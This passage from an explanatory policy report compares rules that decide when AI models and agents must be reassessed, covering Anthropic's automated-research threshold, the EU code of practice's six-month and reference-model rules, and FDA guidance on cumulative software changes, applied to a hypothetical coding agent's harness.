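The two findings are compatible. Suppose the shares measured working time, each task had to wait for the one before, and Claude did its 26% instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Even then, the speed could not double until Claude's share reached 50%. The effect on progress could be smaller still, because computing power also limits research. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

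A trigger based on level would have gone off much earlier. If Anthropic had required a review each time Claude's share rose by ten points, the increase from February to August would have led to at least two reviews. One weakness of the series is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate could look like a change in Claude's role. Rating a sample of February's work again with August's method would help check for this.

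Anthropic's current threshold for automated research includes both kinds of test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is a test of level. A model also crosses it if the rate of progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes from automation. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help. Leaving out AI-assisted periods stops past acceleration from raising the baseline, although a baseline without AI becomes harder to estimate as more of the work involves AI.

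However, the threshold for the level test is very high. A model could lead most of the research without being able to replace the entire staff. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

### The European Union's code of practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, combines three of the four triggers.

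Developers carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and run lighter tests at chosen points along the way. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. Such a change might be further training, access to additional tools or more computing power while the model is running. If developers make the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

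One exception applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must generally have been through the full process.

That last condition stops small differences from building up through a chain of exemptions. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then exempts model B because it is similar to A. The developer can't use B as the reference for model C, because B never had a full assessment. It has to compare C with A or another fully assessed model. The developer still decides which changes are material, but the six-month update gives it a second chance to find material changes it dismissed.

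### Cumulative changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem for longer. Under its rules, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017), the FDA advises manufacturers to compare each modified version with the one it most recently cleared, and to consider the cumulative effect of all the changes since then.

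Suppose a manufacturer makes 12 small changes to a program that reads medical scans. It may decide that none of the first 11 needs a submission and record why. When it makes the twelfth, it has to compare the program with the cleared version, which has none of the changes, and decide whether all 12 together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

This catches slow change between clearances, but each new clearance still resets the reference, as in the chains of medical devices described earlier.

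The FDA also lets manufacturers obtain approval for some changes in advance. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices, completed in December 2024, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, set out a method for developing and testing them, and assess their effects, including how they affect one another and their combined effect. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed method.

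A similar plan for the coding agent might allow new tools for reading code, provided that the agent gets no new permissions and its exploit rate stays within five points of revision 0. The comparison must stay fixed to revision 0, because if the plan let each tool add up to half a point, 20 approved tools could add ten points. The FDA mainly considers whether a device remains safe and works as intended, so its approach would also need to limit unintended abilities.

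### Rules that cover the harness

Most of these rules were written for models, but a change to the harness can increase an agent's abilities just as much.

| Rule | Does a harness change count? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Yes, through the six-month limit on accumulated elicitation methods |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Indirectly, when the next Risk Report considers what deployed models can do |
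| OpenAI | Yes, if an agent or a significant new feature greatly changes the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Not explicitly, since the rule refers to later versions of a model |
| Fivefold rate of progress | Only if it affects benchmark scores, where it may distort the comparison |
| EU code | Yes, including new tools and material changes in how other systems use the model |
| FDA | Yes, since the rules apply to the whole device |

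The FDA's approach fits an agent best because it applies no matter which part of the software changed. The EU code comes closest among the rules for AI, but it applies to the developer of the model. The hypothetical company builds its own harness around a provider's model. The provider might assess the model every six months with a standard harness and never see the search tool, the notes file or the new permissions. The company sees all of them, but none of the AI rules in the table requires it to reassess the agent.

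The company therefore needs its own trigger that covers the model and the harness together. It could require a full assessment after 10 points of growth since revision 0 or after six months, whichever comes first, and immediately when the inventory shows a newly possible path to harm. It should also record which version of this rule was in force at each promotion. Otherwise, if someone later raised the limit from 10 points to 15, the history would show only that every revision had complied.
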